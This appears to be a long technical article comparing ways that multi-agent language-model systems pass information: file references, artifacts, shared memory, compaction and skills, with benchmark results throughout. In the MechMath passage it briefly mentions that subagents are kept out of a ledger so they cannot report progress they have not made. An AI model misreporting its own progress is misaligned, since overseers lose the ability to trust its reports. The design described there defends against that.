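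In 2026 Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, "dynamic workflows", in which the model writes a script that starts subagents. Code can therefore call models in Claude Code too, so the third flaw no longer separates the two kinds of system as it did when OpenCode scored 4.8.

### Training a model for the loop

Most of these systems use models that were not trained for the job, which leads to mistakes. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks until Zhang, Kraska and Khattab added a warning to its instructions. Models also gave their plan as the final answer. In a small experiment in the original paper, training the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on about a thousand example runs by a larger model raised its scores by a median of 28 per cent.

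Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab published a larger study, *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, in November 2026. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the largest increase, the training versions had at most 64,000 tokens and the test versions had 2 to 4 million. The plain model often did better than the recursive one on short tasks, but it lost much of that advantage on long ones. The recursive system's score on long tasks stayed close to its score in training.

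The researchers' explanation is that the root never reads the longer text. It still gets a description and some shortened output, and a program that handles 6,000 lines also handles 600,000. The called models get batches of the usual size. This resembles Ought's list of a thousand items, which needed the same six decisions as a list of one, although the root here is using a learned habit and not replaying a record. The researchers found that the root's work on long tasks was much like its successful runs from training. A coding agent called Pi learned habits that did not work on longer tasks, such as typing out long intermediate lists by hand.

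The same kind of training helped less on eight harder benchmarks, raising the average score of the stronger Qwen3.8-27B from 46.1 to 48.5. The researchers then made new training material by giving Claude Opus 5.5 a separate portion of each benchmark and having it find a program that would solve such tasks, then invent other tasks that the same program solves. In some of these, the replies from called models were fakes prepared in advance, which takes little compute and works because only the root is learning. Fine-tuning on about 8,000 example runs of the root and about 1,500 runs of the models it calls produced RLM-27B.

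| Average per question | Before training | RLM-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on eight benchmarks | 46.1 | 58.5 |
| Turns taken by the root | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Tokens, root and called models together | 721,000 | 385,000 |
| Runs that called another model | 43.2% | 97.4% |
| Runs that hit the 40-turn limit | 32.9% | 1.1% |

The gains are uneven. The score on one benchmark with very long texts rose from 51.4 to 82.0, while the score for search over a large document collection stayed at 65. The artificial tasks were also made with these eight benchmarks in mind, so the result is better evidence of how well a model can prepare for known kinds of task than of how it would do on a new kind.

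The study also compares using a reference alone with adding recursion. Before any training, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 with the text in the prompt, 34.9 as the coding agent Pi with the text in a file, 36.5 with a variable but no model calls, and 46.1 as a recursive language model. The weaker 30-billion-parameter model reversed that order, scoring highest with the text in its prompt (22.6) and lowest as a recursive language model (15.3). A model has to be fairly good at writing and delegating before the loop helps.

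Models needed separate training to use deeper recursion well. The researchers built chains of four tasks in which a correct answer to one unlocks the next, so a model working alone accumulates an ever longer history. RLM-27B finished 55.2 per cent of the chains when it did all four tasks in a single run, but only 47.2 per cent when the instructions suggested solving one task and handing the rest to a fresh copy of the system. After fine-tuning on examples of this kind of delegation, it finished 77.5 per cent. A model that had not first learned the individual tasks dropped from 19.3 to 9.9 per cent after the same fine-tuning. This partly explains Wang's results, since those models had no such training.

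### Passing live objects

The text in `context` is a string. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any object in a Python program, such as a table, an image or a database connection. In its framework, NOOA, a list of a hundred numbers appears in the model's window as a name, the type "list", the length, and the first and last five numbers. The name refers to the whole list, so the model's code can go through all hundred. When a tool returns a table with a million rows, the code likewise assigns it to a variable, and only what the code prints takes up room in the window.

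If a step allows the model only one reply and no code, NOOA pastes the full value into the prompt, up to a size limit, because the model can't open a handle without running code.

Ten models passed 97.9 per cent of 4,400 short tests of whether they could work through this interface. The lowest pass rate, 62 per cent, was on a test that requires the model to keep track of every item in a large batch, much like counting the questions about places. The smaller models passed that test 40 per cent of the time.

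On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 82.2 per cent with NOOA, using about 28 model calls and 1.1 million tokens per task. With Pi it solved 78.2 per cent, using 66 calls and 2.2 million tokens. Furgale and colleagues attribute the saving to keeping tool results in variables, so that they don't pass through the conversation repeatedly. But NOOA differs from Pi in other ways, such as requiring the model to state its evidence and a command that checks the repair before it finishes. Furgale and colleagues did not run NOOA with passing by reference switched off, so how much of the saving it accounts for is unknown. OpenCode's usage was much closer to NOOA's, with about as many calls and 1.3 million tokens.

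A live object can also change, which a message in Christiano's scheme never does. If the code changes a field of the agent, the change persists after that step. NOOA's long-term memory can also store a reference to an object instead of a copy, and it looks the object up again each time the agent recalls the note. This helps a support agent check whether a parcel has arrived, because it gets the current state of the order. But someone investigating why the agent refused a refund last week needs the order's state at that time, which the reference no longer provides.

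## Files and memory stores shared by subagents

A reference in NOOA points to an object inside one running program, so its variable name is meaningless to a model working in another. Subagents usually have their own sessions and often run at different times. If they share a disk, however, they can all open the same file, so many teams of language-model agents use file paths the way Ought's trees used pointers such as #1.

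The simplest arrangement uses files that no one changes after they are written. Suppose a lead model has to explain why Nora, a character in a novel, crashed the car, and it sends a subagent to search for her father's letters. The subagent finds eleven passages, saves them word for word with their page numbers in a file called letters_in_novel.md, and replies with the path and a one-line description: "All eleven passages that mention the letters." The lead model then gives the path to a second subagent, which will write the answer. The second subagent opens the file and reads the exact passages, while the lead model has handled only a few dozen tokens. Builders call a stored result like this an artifact.

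If the first subagent had replied with a summary of the letters, the lead model would have condensed it again in the second subagent's instructions. *Orchestration patterns*, a set of UT Austin course slides, advises passing file paths for this reason. The slides say that a retelling loses source links, qualifiers and open questions first, and that a summary of a summary keeps only the conclusion. This is a teacher's rule of thumb, not a measured result, but in Nora's case the page numbers would be lost first, and anyone checking the answer needs them.

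### Artifacts at Anthropic and Google

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes this arrangement. A lead agent starts several subagents that search in parallel. The subagents can save their output outside the conversation and pass the lead agent a lightweight reference to it. Anthropic says this reduces the information lost as results pass through several stages and saves the tokens needed to copy large outputs through the conversation. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal research test. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the files, because the system also searched in parallel and used far more tokens than an ordinary chat.

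Anthropic has described more than one design. Its advice on context engineering, from the following September, has subagents return short summaries and treats references mainly as something an agent keeps for its own use. Claude Code keeps file paths, stored queries and web links, and loads their contents when it needs them. It can look at the first or last lines of a large file without loading the rest. However, it loads CLAUDE.md, which holds the project's standing instructions, in full at the start. After a compaction, it continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. Anthropic also released a memory tool that lets an agent keep notes in files from one session to the next. Exploring files during the work takes longer than receiving data that has already been retrieved.

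Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source toolkit for building agents, stores artifacts, such as large tables, outside the conversation. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, gives the example of a five-megabyte table. If the table is pasted into the conversation, every later turn includes it, whether or not the model needs it. The toolkit instead stores the table under a name and version number and shows the model only the name and a short summary. If the model needs the data, it calls a tool that loads the artifact into its context. By default, the toolkit removes the content after that model call or task.

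Ought's Patchwork had no step for removing content, so a pointer that somebody had unlocked stayed open in later contexts. Removing the content keeps the window small, but a model that needs the table three times has to load it three times. The version number matters when several agents work on the same report, because two agents that ask for version 2 get the same text even after a third has saved version 3.

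The toolkit also lets developers choose how much of the conversation a subagent inherits. If an agent hands over control completely, the new agent receives the first one's entire working context unless the developer switches this off. A subagent used as a tool gets only its instructions and the artifacts it needs. When a conversation passes from one agent to another, the toolkit relabels the first agent's messages as background so that the second agent doesn't treat those messages, or the actions they describe, as its own.

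### A coordinator that never opens the files

*MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which the coordinating model passes on files without reading them. Each subagent can read the earlier files its task requires, but can write only in its own directory. File permissions enforce this rule, so no later agent can alter or delete what an earlier one produced, and every version can be traced to the agent that wrote it.

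In a typical exchange, a subagent called the sketcher receives one file with a problem and its background. The sketcher breaks the problem into lemmas, which are smaller statements that together give the result, and submits a report file. The coordinator then wakes a verifier and gives it only the file with the proposition to check. The coordinator decides what comes next using a graph of task dependencies and a ledger that lists each task's owner and status. Subagents cannot write in the ledger, which stops them from reporting progress they haven't made.

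Like Ben in the multiplication, the coordinator can't notice a mistake in what it passes on. MechMath can tolerate this because other parts of the system read the files. A program rejects files with the wrong format, verifiers audit the proofs, and the proof checker Lean tests the formal versions. In two months the system solved 11 mathematical problems, including long-standing open ones. Cao and colleagues did not run a version that returned summaries instead of files, so the result shows that the design works, but not that it works better than returning summaries.

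*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, also from July 2026, presents a system that divides material by size and use. The coordinator can put short notes directly into a subagent's starting context, including a style guide, a list of known false statements with counterexamples, and a memo from a scout that has searched the Lean library for useful lemmas, so the next worker doesn't have to repeat the search. The subagent also gets a list of files to read as background and a list of files it may edit. The coordinator thus passes by value the notes that every worker needs, and passes longer material by reference.

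### What the sender forgets to write down

A shared disk helps only if somebody has saved the relevant fact there or named the file that holds it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, describes such a failure. A coordinator received a program's specification, including the exact form in which the program would receive its files, and delegated the coding to subagents. Files in the workspace persisted between calls, but each call started a new conversation, and the subagent saw only the coordinator's instructions.

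An audit of 292 finished programs by seven models found that in 29 of them (9.9 per cent), the coordinator knew the name of a required data field but never passed it to any subagent. This count excludes cases where the coordinator never learned the name, or where a subagent knew it and still made a mistake. The true rate of loss is probably higher, because the audit covered only two parts of the specification. Most lost context, such as a domain rule that never reached the coder, is hard to detect afterwards. Saving the specification as a file and naming that file in every call would have let subagents find the missing field name, provided they opened it.

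The opposite mistake is opening too much. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a developer with three background agents followed a suggestion to check on them. The tool returned one agent's complete transcript, including all its intermediate reasoning and tool output, which added tens of thousands of tokens to the main conversation. The developer had delegated the work to a subagent to keep that material out. A reference to a transcript therefore needs a tool that can show part of it, such as the last few lines.

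### Letting software copy the text

Sometimes a coordinator has already read a text and only needs to send it on. A language model does this by writing the whole text out again, token by token, which is slow and invites copying errors. Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, dealt with this problem at Amazon Web Services through what they call payload referencing. Suppose a supervisor has to get code from a coding agent to a testing agent:

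1. The coding agent replies with a block of code. Software detects the block, gives it an identifier and wraps it in tags.
2. The supervisor reads the reply, including the code.
3. The supervisor writes a message to the testing agent and puts a short tag with the identifier where the code belongs.
4. Software replaces the tag with the full code before the message arrives.

The supervisor passes the code by reference, but the testing agent receives it by value. The scheme reduces only how much the supervisor writes and, unlike Ought's pointers, doesn't reduce how much any agent reads.

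Shu and colleagues ran 30 software development scenarios with and without the feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, played the supervisor and all the specialists. Another model played the customer, and a third judged each conversation against a list of statements, such as that the testing agent had tested the code. A conversation succeeded only if every statement was true at the end.

| | With payload referencing | Without |
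|---|---|---|
| Successful conversations | 90% | 73% |
| Supervisor's communication time per turn | 35.4 s | 48.8 s |
| Tokens per message from the supervisor | 374 | 539 |
| Time the user waited per turn | 168.7 s | 159.8 s |

The supervisor's communication time fell by 27 per cent and the length of its messages by about 30 per cent. Successful conversations rose from 22 to 27 out of 30, but that difference could be luck. It is plausible that the testing agent does better with an exact copy of the code than with a retyped one.

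Users waited nine seconds longer with payload referencing, because their wait also included the other agents' work. Shu and colleagues suggest that the specialists took fewer turns without it, which saved time but may have led to fewer successes. The supervisor's 13 seconds are a small part of a wait of nearly three minutes.

In a more recent system, the subagent writes short references and the coordinator receives the text they point to. In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that teams of coding agents waste effort when several subagents search the same files and each quotes long excerpts in its reply. They replaced the searchers with a single subagent, the Librarian, whose session lasts for the entire task, so it remembers earlier searches. It answers a question with a brief explanation and commands that name a file and a range of lines. Software runs the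 commands and gives the excerpts to the coordinator.

Cho and colleagues measured the graphics processors' electricity use because an output token took between 30 and 1,000 times as much energy as an input token. They added the Librarian to two existing agent teams, each with two open models, and tested them on 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 newer ones. Energy per task fell by 11 to 30 per cent, and the teams repaired at least as many programs as before. Both the Librarian's long memory and its short replies contribute to this saving.

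### When the worker reads a different file

Inserting text guarantees that the recipient sees it, whereas a recipient given a file path decides whether to read the file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) traced what can go wrong with that decision. Agents had to answer 158 multiple-choice questions that required running PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. In one version, the agent received the report directly, cut to 100,000 characters if necessary. In the other, it received a table of contents with line numbers and could open the parts it wanted.

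GPT-5.1 lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when given the table of contents instead of the pasted report, and GPT-5.2 lost 7.9. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within a point. Because the simulator is deterministic, Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find the step at which each agent had failed. The agents had computed the right value about as often as with the pasted report, but had then taken their answers from somewhere else.

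The simulator can write selected results to a second file, with more digits than the report. The GPT models often set up such a file and skipped the report, which they never opened in 42 to 60 per cent of their runs with the table of contents. In one question, the possible answers for a pH included 2.750 and 2.751, and the report gave 2.751. GPT-5.1 opened only its own file, which gave 2.75065, dropped the last two digits and chose 2.750. When truncating the number leads to a wrong option and rounding leads to the right one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

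To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions and continued from that point in both ways. The table of contents still lowered the score by 9.4 points. Telling the agents to round correctly made no difference, but telling them to trust the report almost entirely ended the skipping, and agents that saw the correct value then chose the right answer about 99 per cent of the time. Pasting the report whenever it fitted also worked.

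This test used a program's output, and the result might differ for a subagent's saved findings. Still, an agent with two files that seem to have the same content may open the more convenient one, so whoever passes a path should also say which file is authoritative. The coding agents in the previous section, which did much better with their text in a file than in the prompt, had only one version to open.

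An experiment to decide between files and returned summaries would keep the subagents, tools and questions the same and change only the form of the reply. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) lists a closely related test as future work, which would prevent agents from writing files, or keep their notes in memory, and change nothing else. Its records show that agents reopened saved evidence before answering, at least in some cases, but not whether this improved the answers.

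### Christiano's case against changing anything

All these designs work best if a file's content doesn't change after someone shares its path. Christiano's meta-execution required the same of every message, because each worker knows so little.

Suppose #1 is a list of people who might be looking for the letters. Ada and Ben both hold the pointer, in different parts of the tree. Ada asks Carla to tidy the list, and Carla removes a man who died in chapter two. Ada may have wanted that, but Ben is asking who knew about the letters before the funeral, and the dead man matters most to that question. Carla can't see Ben's workspace or find out that it exists, so she can't know whether she should remove the name.

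Programmers deal with this by agreeing on what each part of a program may change, and these agreements differ from program to program. The workers in a tree have to know them before they begin, since nobody can rely on a worker to discover the right convention from a few lines of text. Christiano concluded that the tree would be stuck with whatever conventions its workers started with, and that these would have to suit every task. If nothing can change, the workers need only one convention, which is to reply accurately and helpfully, and they don't need to know who else uses the material. For example, Carla returns #2, a new list without the dead man, and Ben still has #1.

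Ought makes the same point in its taxonomy, where it says a worker's duty is to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked. That duty is clear as long as a worker affects the rest of the tree only through the reply, but it becomes unclear if the worker can also affect someone on a distant branch who never asked for anything.

If every reply in a tree is immutable, workers can't improve an early answer, and a mistake by the worker at the top makes the whole answer wrong. The outside world also changes after a reply is written. The taxonomy includes several ways to allow change without the trouble that Carla caused.

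The first is to keep every workspace open after its reply. Each question starts with the reply "I don't know", which people improve in small steps. Whenever a reply changes, the software puts the new version in the workspace that asked for it and marks that workspace as stale, meaning that somebody has to look at it again. If a worker rewrites a subquestion, the software marks the workspace below as stale instead. Carla's correction would reach Ada as a visible change, and Ada would decide what to do about it. The tree records which workspace depends on which, so Carla doesn't need to know. But many workspaces may be stale at once, and no worker sees enough of the tree to choose between them. Ought thought that going through all of them repeatedly might be enough in theory, although the order could greatly affect efficiency.

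The second kind is a reference that nobody can copy, such as the &1 that stood for a customer in a live conversation. If only one worker at a time can hold it, that worker can act on whatever it refers to without surprising another holder. This suits things that have to change, such as a computer that remembers its last command, but the workers have to take turns.

The third treats a changing situation as a series of fixed ones. The tree gets the conversation so far as #1 and works out the next message to the customer. After the customer replies, the program starts again with #1 pointing to the longer transcript. Stale marks avoid repeating all the work, since only the workspaces that depended on the new part of the transcript need attention.

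### Relay: ten minutes each in the same document

Ought also tried a mutable workspace. In late 2018, Ben Goldhaber built Relay, a web app in which people worked on a problem one after another. Each person had ten minutes with a shared Google document and a code editor, and could change anything in them before a stranger took over. Relay did not require people to ask subquestions, since the aim was to see how they would divide the work without a prescribed method.

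The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four of them. The attempts took about 47 hours.

That result is weaker evidence against dividing the work than it seems. At ten minutes per attempt, the 47 hours gave the average puzzle seven attempts, or 70 minutes in total, and 15 of the 40 puzzles got fewer than five attempts. Ought noted that some participants could not have solved these puzzles alone either. Without figures for one person working on the same puzzles for 70 minutes, nobody can tell how many of the 36 failures came from dividing the work.

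Participants' difficulties are more informative than their score. Most people needed several attempts to learn to leave the next person in a better position rather than get as far as possible themselves. The code they inherited from strangers sometimes contained mistakes, so each participant had to choose between trusting it and using part of their ten minutes to check it.

Ought listed a few habits that seemed to help. Participants used some of their turn to restate the problem more simply for the next person. They wrote tests for the parts of the solution, so that the next person could run a test without reading the code behind it. They also kept a list of tasks and marked those that were ready to take. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which methods were best, and moved on to small regular teams.

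### Blackboards

Language-model agents now commonly share stores that they can modify. A store that all members of a team can read and write is often called a blackboard, after an older AI design in which several programs worked on a problem by adding to a common record. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that the first teams of language-model agents kept separate memories and sent each other messages, but as the teams grew, they repeated work and used a lot of resources to communicate. Shared stores reduced the duplication, but they became cluttered, agents competed to write to them, and there was no good way to control what each agent could see.

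*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) tests a shared board on questions whose answers lie in a large collection of data files. In the usual arrangement, a main agent calls its subagents one after another. In the blackboard version, it posts a request on the board, and the relevant subagents work on it independently and in parallel. This version scored 18.8 per cent higher than the usual arrangement at 1.8 times the cost, and 54.1 per cent higher than a system that only retrieves matching files, at 2.3 times the cost. Both gains are relative, not percentage points. Running times were similar, and the advantage over the usual arrangement grew with the size of the collection.

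With file paths and messages, the sender has to know what the recipient needs. A blackboard that every agent reads addresses this weakness, because agents can see a data field on the board even if the coordinator forgot to mention it. But more agents then read more text, which references are meant to prevent.

It is also hard to tell how much the shared store itself contributes. Another system, described in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), uses software to choose which agent acts next based on the current state of the board. The paper attributes the system's better results and lower costs partly to the shared information and partly to this choice, since agents with nothing to add do not run. The second factor has little to do with sharing data, and the explanation is an interpretation of the results that was not tested in a separate experiment.

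*Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (Giurgiu and Nidd, 2025) proposes sharing still more, through a cache where agents on related tasks can find earlier results by their meaning. In its example, one agent at a logistics company studies customer complaints, and another reuses those results while looking for the cause of late deliveries. Giurgiu and Nidd have not built or tested the system, and matching by meaning can produce false matches, which Ought's exact matching avoided.

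### Overwrites and stale reads

When several agents can change the same file, they can overwrite each other's work without noticing. Suppose Dev and Emma both open a list of three suspects. Dev adds a fourth and saves. Emma, whose copy still has the original three, adds a different fourth and saves. This erases Dev's addition, and neither of them gets an error message. *S-Bus* (2026) reproduces this with four agents writing to the same entry at once, in a store that keeps whichever version arrives last. Work disappeared silently in all 20 trials. That was almost inevitable under the store's rule, so the experiment mostly shows that language-model agents do nothing to prevent such losses. The paper also cites an analysis of 200 records from systems in real use, which attributed 23 to 31 per cent of the failures in LangGraph, a popular framework, to inconsistent shared data.

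One remedy is to give every file a single writer, as MechMath does with its separate directories and the tensor-network team does with its lists of files to edit. Another, long used in databases, is to accept a change only if the writer has seen the latest version. The store then rejects Emma's list, and she has to read Dev's before trying again. To do this, the store needs to know what each agent has read. S-Bus logs what it delivers to each agent over the network, so the agents don't have to report what they read. But the log misses anything an agent learned another way, such as an old list included in its instructions.

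Reading shared files also causes problems. A function in an ordinary program can use an address to look up the current value whenever it needs it, but a language model that opens a file gets a copy of the text in its context. The data has in effect been passed by value, and the copy doesn't change when the file does. *CoAgent* (2026) calls the result a stale-view gap. For example, an agent that reads that a parcel is in Leeds will go on treating Leeds as its location after another agent has recorded that it is in York. Agent systems usually add to the context without rewriting it, partly because providers can process unchanged text again with little computation.

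This problem is especially serious for the Librarian, because its purpose is to remember what it has read while other agents edit the files. Before every call, Cho and colleagues' software gives it a list of the files and lines that have changed since the last call, and instructs it to reread those places before relying on its memory. This is similar to Ought's stale marks, but Ought marked a whole workspace for somebody to redo, while the Librarian only gets a warning that it might disregard. TomasuLLM, which runs tool calls ahead of time, checks file versions in software, so it doesn't depend on the model heeding a warning.

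Unlike files, stores of facts also need a rule for contradictions. If one agent saves "the customer prefers email" and another saves "the customer prefers phone calls", a third may find either. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial service that marks an entry as inactive when a newer one contradicts it. The paper lists related failures that such a service has to prevent: changes that don't reach every agent, contradictions that remain in the store, facts that reach agents that should not see them, and facts whose source is no longer recorded. It also measures how long a new fact takes to become visible to the other agents, which keep working with the old one until then.

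Marking an entry inactive instead of deleting it restores part of what Christiano wanted. A store that keeps superseded entries with their dates can supply an order's earlier state, which NOOA's live references lose.

Processor designers met these problems decades ago, when several processors first shared one memory, and wrote exact rules for when one processor's changes become visible to the others and in what order. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) argued that agent systems needed similar rules and had none. It also pointed out that agents need a way to reconcile conflicting records when they read them. By June, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cited a set of such rules that Khan had worked out and checked by computer, with names for the errors that occur when agents write to the same store at the same time. Such rules can determine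 which version of the suspect list Ben will see and when, but whether Carla should have removed the dead man still depends on what Ben needs the list for.

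## How much information references save, and what still gets lost

A summary changes the text and a reference does not, so it is tempting to call passing by reference lossless. The file behind a path does keep every word. But a worker can make use of those words only if five things are true:

1. The text behind the reference is complete and unchanged.
2. The reference reaches the worker who needs it.
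3. The worker realises that it is worth opening.
4. The worker opens the right part.
5. The worker understands that part without the background its author had.

"Lossless" describes only the first.

### A relay of five workers

A simple calculation with made-up probabilities shows how much the other conditions can matter. Suppose a detail has to pass through five workers in a row. If each writes a summary that keeps the detail with probability 0.9, the detail survives all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If each instead passes on a reference with probability 0.99, the reference arrives with probability 0.95, but the last worker still has to open it. If the last worker does so with probability 0.8, the detail gets through with probability 0.76. If the last worker opens it with probability 0.5, the detail gets through with probability 0.48, which is worse than with summaries.

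With *n* relays, a probability *p* that a summary keeps the detail and a probability *r* that a relay passes on the reference, the reference does better when the last worker opens it with a probability *q* such that

$$q > \left(\frac{p}{r}\right)^n$$

| Relays | Detail survives the summaries | Reference arrives | How often the last worker must open it to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
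| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

References therefore gain most in long chains. For a single handover, a careful summary may well be safer.

The probability of opening combines the chances that the last worker realises the reference matters, finds the right part and understands it. If each is 0.85, the detail gets through with probability 0.58, just below the figure for summaries.

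In one respect, the model understates how much information references preserve, because it counts an unopened file as lost. If a second worker has a 50% chance of opening a file the first ignored, the figure rises from 0.48 to 0.71. But the second worker sees the same label and may ignore the file for the same reason.

### What repeated summaries lose

In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries until one covered the whole book. About 5 per cent of the results matched the average quality of summaries by people. ReadAgent, a Google system from 2024, kept the original text available. It divided a text into pages and wrote a gist of each, which served as a long label on a reference to that page. To answer a question, the model read the gists and chose which pages to look up in full.

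Models have improved greatly since then, but passing text along a chain still distorts it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) sent texts through chains of translations and back into the original language. Longer chains distorted the text more, as did adding languages or models. Making the output less random and the instructions stricter reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tests the first condition. It put 2,000 pharmacology facts into Claude's context, compressed them from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, and asked about 20 facts chosen at random. Claude answered eight correctly and said it no longer had the other twelve, rather than inventing answers. Heavy losses were inevitable because compression left only about 1.5 characters per fact. A store that kept the facts whole returned all 20.

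*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has a more realistic test, using agents that work for hours and compact their context many times. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet, or submitting anything derived from the original. These three rules appear only in the first message. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary instructions asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

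These losses slow after the first summary, unlike those in the simple relay. About one rule remained after ten summaries, which works out at a loss of roughly 7 per cent per round after the first. If every summary had lost the same share as the first, less than a tenth of a rule would have remained. The models compact at different rates, so the later averages come from a different mix of runs, but a detail that survives the first summary seems fairly likely to survive the next.

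Summaries also lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. Salle and colleagues checked which of 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions the next summary kept. The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 35.9 per cent of those about how to work, and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers' explanation is that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the instructions about what to leave alone.

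The agents' scores fell much less. The timing of compaction made little difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 held up even after 16 or more rounds. Salle and colleagues think this is because the agents' progress was on disk, where they could read it again. Nobody ran the same tasks without the disk, but the results suggest that references help, since the work agents had saved survived compaction while the rules, which nobody had saved, were lost.

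The effect of compaction also depends on the task. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), it hurt search more at later rounds, while coding improved. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that as the context grows, summaries become less stable in length and content, so an agent can't predict which details it will lose.

### Getting the reference to the worker

Copying errors are less dangerous in a reference than in a summary. A worker who mistypes a path usually gets an error message, but *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the reader of a summary cannot detect a mistake from the summary alone.

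The bigger danger is that nobody sends the reference, as when the coordinators in *AppSci-Bench* failed to pass on a field name they knew. Software can remove that risk for one agent's own history. Salle and colleagues tested a version of compaction that saved the complete history to a file and gave the file's location in the summary. Nothing was missing and the agent had the path, so the first two conditions held.

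Access to the file didn't help on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents may have seldom opened the file, or it may have held little that they couldn't find in their own work, but we can't tell which from the scores.

### Files that nobody opens

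The best measurements of opening references come from agent skills. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of job, such as editing spreadsheets. Skills use lazy expansion with a label. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes how the agent starts with only a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 for each skill, and loads the instructions when it decides to use one.

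In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open models 82 tasks along with the skills each task needed, then added irrelevant skills to the list. With none added, the agents opened 73.6 per cent of the skills they needed. With 1,000 added, they opened 27.4 per cent, and in about half the runs they opened no skill. They rarely opened a wrong one. On tasks that needed four or more skills, the share of needed skills they opened fell from 58.8 to 14.8 per cent.

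In the relay of five, a reference would have a 0.70 chance of delivering its detail at the first of those rates and a 0.26 chance at the second, compared with 0.59 for the summaries.

When Liu and colleagues gave the same models the same list of more than 1,000 skills and asked them only to choose, the models picked 73.9 per cent of the needed ones. They had trouble choosing when they also had to read files, plan commands and complete the task.

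Success rates partly hid this. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 went from opening 81.3 per cent of the needed skills to 30.9 per cent, but its success rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 per cent. The effect was clearer for the three open models, which solved 29.2 per cent of tasks within three tries with no skills, 51.6 per cent with only the right ones, and 38.6 per cent with the right ones among 1,000 others. Adding the other skills removed more than half of the benefit, even though the right ones were still available.

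Whether an agent opens a file also varies from run to run. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) had agents repeat each task five times. On investment-banking and law tasks, the agents read a workflow skill in all five runs on only 28 to 47 per cent of the tasks. On simulated customer work for a bank and a car insurer, they did so on every task. An agent is less likely to open everything it needs when a job requires several files. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if an agent opens each of four skills with an independent probability of 0.6, it opens all four only 13 per cent of the time.

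A skill is a standing offer of help, which an agent can overlook more easily than an instruction such as "read letters_in_novel.md before you answer". Agents therefore probably open files that a coordinator names in a request more often than they open skills.

### What goes on the label

Liu and colleagues tried to find out why extra skills distracted the agents. On ten of the tasks, with 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, they replaced parts of the irrelevant skills' labels with blank placeholders of about the same length and left the needed skills' labels unchanged.

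| Labels of the irrelevant skills | Needed skills opened |
|---|---|
| Names, descriptions and locations all readable | 18.6% |
| Names hidden | 43.7% |
| Descriptions hidden | 63.3% |
| Everything hidden | 63.9% |
| All readable, but the agent must consider skills before starting | 44.6% |
| No irrelevant skills installed | 73.5% |

The two rows with only one field hidden come from a single run per task and model, but the length of the list can explain little of the loss, because the placeholders kept it long. The descriptions caused most of the loss, apparently because each one reads like something the agent might do next. This fits the account of attention in which competing text hurts more than length.

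The best remedy in the study was to choose the skills in a separate step before the work starts. A model reads the whole list, or a search narrows it down, and the working agent sees at most five skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, letting a model choose from the full list brought the success rate back to 51.6 per cent. But a skill that turns out to matter halfway through the work may not be among those chosen.

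Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports the company's test of the other obvious remedy, better instructions. The tasks involved features of Next.js, Vercel's web framework, that were too new for the models to know from training. Their documentation was available as a skill.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A skill it could open | 53% |
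| The skill, and an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation files, always in view | 100% |

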